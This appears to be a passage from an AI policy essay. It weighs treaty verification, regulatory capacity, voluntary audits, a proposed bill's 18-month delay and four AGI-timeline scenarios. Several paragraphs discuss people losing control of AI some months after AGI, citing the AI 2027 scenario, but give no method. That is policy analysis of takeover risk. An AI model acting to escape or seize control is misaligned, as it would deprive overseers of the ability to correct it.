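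People may also need time to think of inspections that both sides will accept. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives a Cold War example in which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove that they were scrapping bombers. They eventually agreed to saw the planes in half and leave them where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks many people who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have considered the question for less than a day.

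The planners don't expect an agreement to last forever. According to Astral Codex Ten, either side could use the 1.5% of chips it might have hidden to build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make cheating easier every year. Political relations could break down too; the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement signed long before AGI might therefore end when it is most needed.

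One reader of AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that politicians would follow the plan. The reader thought that if politicians came to fear superintelligence, they might take over the AI companies instead, which voters would find easier to understand.

Governments need trained inspectors and workable rules in place before AGI arrives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. The paper also examines a proposal for a federal agency to evaluate every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, developers could release a model anyway if the agency missed its deadline, so the rule would have little effect until the agency had enough staff and tools.

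Protection against theft also has to be in place before AGI, since a company can't take back a stolen AGI. So does the legal power to inspect and halt models that companies use only internally. If a company can go from AGI to superintelligence in months, officials won't have time to create that power afterwards.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments build the capacity to regulate AI well now, but hold off on heavy regulation unless the need becomes clear. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for new institutions to evaluate AI and track its progress. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responds to the employees' open letter with measures they think governments would have little reason to regret. Building capacity first makes sense if governments will have time to act between the evidence becoming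 clear and the point of no return. If that gap is short, they would also need to decide in advance what evidence would trigger a rule.

Six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which a group of companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reports that the six must also have internal safety teams by then, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those dates are early enough to matter even if AGI arrives in 2027. But the commitments are voluntary, and an auditor hired in December will know little about the company by January.

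The SAFE AI Act would go much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being told to, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

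If Congress passed the act in June 2027, most of its measures would begin 18 months later, in December 2028. Whether that delay is minor or fatal could depend on the time between AGI and the point of no return. If AGI arrived in December 2027 and people lost control five months later, as they do in *AI 2027*, those measures would start seven months too late. If the point of no return came ten years after AGI, they would be in force for nine of those years.

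Some rules apply only once AI can replace most workers or take over important decisions. They include ways of sharing the income from AI, limits on giving AI control of weapons, and requirements to use AI labour for safety research. In *AI 2040*, for example, payments to every citizen begin in 2033. Governments can leave the details until they see how the economy changes, but the basic rights might have to become law before AGI, while governments still need their voters.

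### Four combinations of dates

A donor or government can combine the two timelines into four scenarios, since AGI may arrive soon or late and the gap may be short or long. Forethought's argument suggests that early AGI with a short gap and late AGI with a long gap are more likely, because the same obstacles would slow both AGI and takeoff. The other two are still possible. AGI could come soon but need decades to build enough robots, or it could come late and improve very quickly using chips that had accumulated during a pause.

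In the table, "soon" means within about three years and "late" means after ten or more. A long gap helps only if the point of no return is also well after AGI, so the table assumes that it is.

| AGI | Gap | Work this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | Short | Safeguards that already work, protection against theft, emergency plans, and legal power to halt training and internal use. Experienced people work on these now, and donors spend quickly. |
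| Soon | Long | Auditors and regulators who can start within a few years, an agreement with China, defences against misuse, and money and chips reserved for AI-assisted safety research. |
| Late | Short | Basic alignment research, new researchers, well-tested ways to verify a treaty, and triggers agreed in advance, because there would be little time to respond after AGI. |
| Late | Long | New research fields and institutions, careers in government, AI safety work in China, and laws that keep power widely shared. Donors can invest more and spend more slowly. |
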